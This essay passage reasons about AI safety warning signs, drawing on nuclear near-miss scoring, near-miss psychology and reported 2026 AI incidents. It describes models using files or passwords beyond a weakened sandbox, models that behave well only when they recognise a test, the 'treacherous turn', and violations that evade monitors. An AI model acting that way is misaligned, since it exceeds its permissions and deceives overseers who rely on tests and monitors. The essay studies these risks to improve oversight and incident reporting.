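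Even a fairly good warning produces mostly false alarms when the danger is unlikely. If it sounds in 80 percent of the cases heading for collapse and 20 percent of the others, it raises the estimated probability of collapse from 10 percent to only 31 percent. Du Plessis and colleagues stress that the right response then depends on the cost of acting. A precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking if it costs less than 31 percent of that loss, and a free one is worth taking even without a warning.

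### Policy that switches back and forth

*Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, by Tankov and De Angelis, models how a planner should act when the evidence is this noisy. In the model, nobody knows how much carbon the world can emit before the climate tips, and measurement noise makes it hard to tell whether it has tipped. People are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point but want to avoid the damage after it. The best policy then alternates between strong and weak periods as the perceived risk of catastrophe rises and falls.

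A planner who follows the same rule throughout might still be accused of panic and then of complacency. Suppose the planner tightens policy when the estimated probability that the threshold is near rises above 15 percent, and relaxes it when the estimate falls below 8 percent. One incident raises the estimate from 10 to 18 percent, so the planner tightens policy. A quiet year lowers the estimate to 11 percent and a second lowers it to 7 percent, so the planner relaxes policy.

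In Liski and Salanié's model of delayed disasters, a planner may also retreat and later advance, but only the continued absence of disaster changes the planner's mind. With noisy detection, one misleading measurement can start a strong period or end it too early. Ending it too early is the worse mistake for AI, because once a developer publishes a more capable model, it can't be withdrawn in the next strong period.

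### How nuclear engineers score near misses

In 1978 a review committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse precursors more closely, and in 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme that followed measures an event's severity. Analysts use a model of the plant's equipment and its operators' likely actions to calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If a plant has three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, an event that defeats one of them leaves a 1 in 100 chance of core damage. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

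Adding up these chances gives the number of accidents to expect. For the significant precursors of the 1970s, the NRC's figures add up to almost exactly 1, and the decade had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, which the list excludes. The close match is partly luck, since 0.7 of the total comes from just two events, an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant and a fire at Browns Ferry that began when an engineer used a candle to check for air leaks. For 1980 to 2023, the total is about 0.06. Counting accidents alone would give one for the first period and none for the second, too few to show how far the danger fell.

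The scores also show that a simple count can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) identifies 74 precursors in ten years, two of which carried about 65 percent of the total risk. Removing half of the other 72 would nearly halve the count but reduce the risk by less than a fifth. The NRC also thinks its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are too low, because the screening rules typically left out equipment failures when a backup was still working.

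An event can be informative even if its score is low. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant. The NRC put the chance of core damage at one in a thousand, the lowest value on its list of significant precursors. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and contributed to the meltdown. The score measured how close Davis-Besse had come to an accident, but the event was valuable mainly because it revealed a sequence of failures that could happen at other plants.

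AI developers can't yet use this method, because they have no equivalent of the plant model. An analyst can still record which safeguards failed in an incident and which one stopped it, but multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would give false precision. A capable agent that gets past one safeguard is probably better than average at getting past the next, so the safeguards don't fail independently.

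### Why people misread near misses

People often become less careful after a near miss. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when only chance prevented a failure. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions.

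The mistake may be part of a wider habit. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, report that people attribute success and failure too much to skill and effort and too little to luck.

People can still be right to feel safer after a near miss. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be strong, holding 99 times in 100, or weak, holding half the time. If the safeguard stops an attack, the chance that it is strong rises from 50 to 66 percent. If the attacker's computer crashes before the attack tests the safeguard, the chance stays at 50 percent. In both cases people have learned that such attacks happen, which is a reason for more concern. Investigators of a near miss therefore have to find out what prevented the disaster.

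### The AI evidence of 2026

Each of the main results from 2026 can be read as both worrying and reassuring. In November, Anthropic reported on tests in which researchers had deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used files or passwords from outside the sandbox less than a tenth as often as the earlier Mythos 5.

The reassuring explanation is that Anthropic found a bad habit and trained it away, which would mean that safety work is raising the threshold as capability grows. The worrying explanation is that the newer model is better at noticing tests. A model that oversteps its limits in 40 percent of real tasks, but never when it suspects a test, would overstep in only 3 percent of tests if it recognised a little over 92 percent of them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other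 recent models. But Opus 5.5, which voiced suspicion less often, had almost the same low rate of overstepping, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. That evidence would be stronger if voiced suspicion were a reliable measure of actual suspicion.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Someone who believes the danger is growing can argue from this that alignment does not improve automatically with each new model. Someone who believes correction is working can reply that the tests found the problem and the company gave up a release because of it. Both are right about what happened, but they disagree about how many such models the tests miss, and a single shelved model can't settle that. If tests catch 90 percent of unsafe models, developers release about one for every nine they stop,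 whereas if tests catch half, developers release as many as they stop.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its release could mean that OpenAI fixed the cause of the problem, or only that training had removed the behaviour the tests measure. Tests that OpenAI had not used during training would help distinguish between these possibilities.

METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess in October was that the claim was true, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If the models could not have caused a catastrophe, none would have happened whether the safeguards were good or bad, so the absence of one is no evidence that the safeguards work.

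This is reassuring for a developer that stays at the July level but worrying for one that plans to go much further, because limited capability is the one protection that every new model weakens. METR also lacked confidence that its methods would detect a higher risk. Safeguards may improve before developers need to rely on them, and it is plausible that review by an outsider with inside access is itself a form of correction. But the record so far can't confirm that future safeguards will be adequate.

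The year's real incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's test agents and the unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's test runs, can also be read in two ways, because staff found and investigated the problems, but only after the agents had acted. The incidents are good evidence that present controls sometimes fail, but weaker evidence that a catastrophic threshold is near, because badly contained agents could cause such incidents at many levels of capability.

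### When a model recognises the test

Unlike an aquifer, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. In nearly every case it examined, the AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, but if models do change their behaviour, a clean result loses most of its value.

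Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is unsafe. An unsafe model fails a certain test 60 percent of the time, and a safe one fails 5 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to 4.5 percent. But if an unsafe model recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, it fails only 6 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 9.9 percent.

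Where critical slowing down works as a warning sign, it gets stronger as the threshold approaches. But the measured rate of bad behaviour in tests could fall as the danger grows, because more capable models are probably better at spotting a test. Developers can look for this by making some tests harder to distinguish from real work, and by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If the rates of bad behaviour are similar in both, test recognition is unlikely to explain a good result, at least for behaviour common enough to appear in ordinary use.

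### Thresholds without precursors

Some thresholds may give no warning, like the one in Tsur and Zemel's aquifer model. For AI, the mechanism behind a catastrophe might not operate below a certain level of capability. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes one such case, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with hostile aims cooperates while it is weak because it expects that acting on them early would fail. Its good behaviour would then be no evidence about its aims. However, a system that misjudged its chances might act too soon, so even this danger could produce an incident before a disaster.

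A quiet record can reassure us only so much, because a near threshold might produce no extra incidents. Suppose the 10 percent chance of a near threshold is split evenly between a kind that produces extra incidents and a silent kind that doesn't. One quiet year then lowers the chance to 8 percent instead of 6. Many more quiet years could almost rule out the first kind, but the total would never fall below 5.3 percent, because quiet years are as likely with a silent threshold nearby as with a distant threshold. Only a better understanding of the mechanism could lower it further.

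### What incident reports should contain

A useful incident report would give the number of tasks in which the incident could have happened, since ten incidents in a thousand tasks and ten in a billion call for different responses. It would also describe the model's capability, its safeguards, and how closely people were monitoring it. With this information, analysts could see whether incidents per task rise with capability while monitoring stays the same, which would suggest an approaching threshold.

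Developers can measure how much their monitors miss by planting violations for them to find. If the monitors catch 30 out of 50, they probably catch about 60 percent of similar real ones, so 12 reported incidents imply about 20 in total. This estimate will be too low if capable models hide their violations better than people hid the planted ones.

The report should also include what stopped the incident, whether that was a safeguard or luck, and any sign that the model suspected a test. If definitions change, analysts need to rescore old incidents, because otherwise a new screening rule can look like a change in safety. They should also record successful tests, since a list of failures alone can't show how often failures happen.

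The nuclear programme offers some practical rules. A second analyst checks each evaluation of a potential precursor, and plant operators have 30 days to review a finding before it becomes final. The NRC publishes its detailed analyses, including those of events that turned out not to be precursors, and the programme is meant to stay independent of the people who license plants. It also doesn't rely only on what operators report. One of the ten precursors the NRC identified for 2024 came from an inspection finding for which the plant had issued no event report.

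If developers expect punishment for every incident, they have a reason to look less hard for incidents. The number of reports may then fall, and the regulator won't be able to tell whether AI has become safer or developers have stopped looking. To avoid this, the regulator could treat prompt reports leniently and punish concealment heavily.
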